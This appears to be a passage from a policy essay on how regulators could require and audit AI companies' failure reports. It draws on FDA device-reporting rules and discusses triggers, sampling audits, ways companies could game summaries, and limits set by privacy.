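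None of the FDA's conditions directly covers a rise in a familiar malfunction, so AI rules should add a sixth trigger for a sharp increase in any row of the table of counts. If the table has 100 rows, the regulator would have to set the threshold high enough to avoid a false alarm every quarter.

The FDA's two-year wait before most new types of device qualify for summary reporting would be far too long for AI, since a company may replace a model within months. A rule could instead require itemized reports on the first 500 failures after each major release.

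A trigger can produce too many reports to read. If 8,000 failures meet one of the conditions, the company could send a one-line coded entry for each and full accounts of 300 chosen at random. The regulator would then have the date, version and setting of every case, which is enough to see when and where a problem began.

### How companies could game the summaries

Companies have exploited loose reporting rules before. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that answered NHTSA's questions about defects with confusing language and denied that the problems affected safety. One later recalled its cars for the same problems. Wei and Heim also cite a study of US state laws that excused companies from reporting stolen data if it was encrypted. Some companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about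 data breaches.

If a company filed 30,000 of its 40,000 failures under a category as broad as "incorrect answer", the summary would be accurate but almost useless. The FDA's order on device summaries, *Medical Devices and Device-Led Combination Products* (2018), warns companies not to "over bundle" reports in a way that obscures important details, and limits each summary to one brand, model and set of problem codes. This limit would be harder to enforce for AI, which has no agreed list of codes. An auditor could ask two people to sort 300 accounts from one category by cause. If both find the same five causes, the company should have filed five summaries.

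Very narrow categories can hide a problem too. If a company splits one fault into 60 types with a few cases each, none will look important. An auditor could ignore the company's labels, run the same software on all the accounts and see which types it merges.

A company can avoid an itemized report by saying that a failure belongs to a known type. But two failures can look alike and have different causes, as with the pumps' blank screens. The rule should therefore require a match in cause as well as in symptoms, and a company that doesn't know the cause should say so.

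An auditor could check these claims by drawing 300 cases at random from, say, 36,000 that the company filed as known. If all 300 were filed correctly, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the total, or 360 cases, are misfiled. This is reassuring about the company's honesty, but any misfiled cases could still include a new hazard.

If serious failures need individual reports, a company has a reason to rate them as minor. To check for this, an auditor could rate a sample again without seeing the company's ratings. Some disagreement is normal, since clinicians often disagreed about ChatGPT's replies in OpenAI's tests. But honest mistakes in the middle of the scale should go in both directions. If the auditor disagrees with 30 middle ratings and finds 28 of them too low, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The auditor could also compare the ratings with refunds, complaints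 and lawsuits, which may show harm that wasn't visible in the conversation.

### What an auditor could check

An audit has to check the summary against the raw logs in both directions. The auditor picks failures reported in the summary and looks for their original records to see whether the counts are real. The auditor also searches the raw logs for failures that never reached the summary. The second check is more important here because a company has more reason to leave failures out than to invent them.

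Suppose an auditor reads 10,000 random conversations that company A's monitoring did not flag, and finds ten failures. That rate of 0.1% implies that the monitoring missed about 10,000 failures in the company's 10 million conversations. This matches the planted-failure test, which suggested that company A finds 40,000 of its 50,000 failures and misses the other 10,000. The true number of missed failures could be from about 5,000 to 18,000, but even this rough estimate would easily distinguish company A from company B, which misses 80,000.

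The auditor could also check:

- whether the number of conversations in the summary matches the company's billing or server records;
- whether the company relabelled old failures when it released a new version;
- whether staff deleted records after a complaint or a lawsuit;
- whether the sample of accounts was random, which is easiest to ensure if the auditor draws it after the quarter's records are closed.

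Retention rules would have to make these checks possible. An AI company could keep the full record of each failure and a random sample of conversations in which it found none. This would be less intrusive than keeping every conversation, but it would make the causes of some failures harder to trace.

The auditor must also be free to choose what to examine. In its pilot, Anthropic paid for the analysis, reviewed every cluster and had the final say over what data to share, though the researchers could publish unwelcome findings. This arrangement was reasonable for a first research experiment, but it would be too weak for an audit because a company that misreported its failures could withhold the evidence.

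Privacy limits these checks more than anything else. An auditor who reads 10,000 ordinary conversations will see things that users didn't mean anyone else to read, and redaction can remove the clue that explains a failure. The auditor could start with invented conversations and with data from users who have agreed to share it, as METR's study of Claude Code did. But people who agree to share may use a chatbot differently from those who refuse, so the auditor would sometimes need to read other conversations too, on the company's own computers and without taking copies. To check failures at a customer that keeps its own logs, such as a bank or hospital, the auditor would also need access from that customer.
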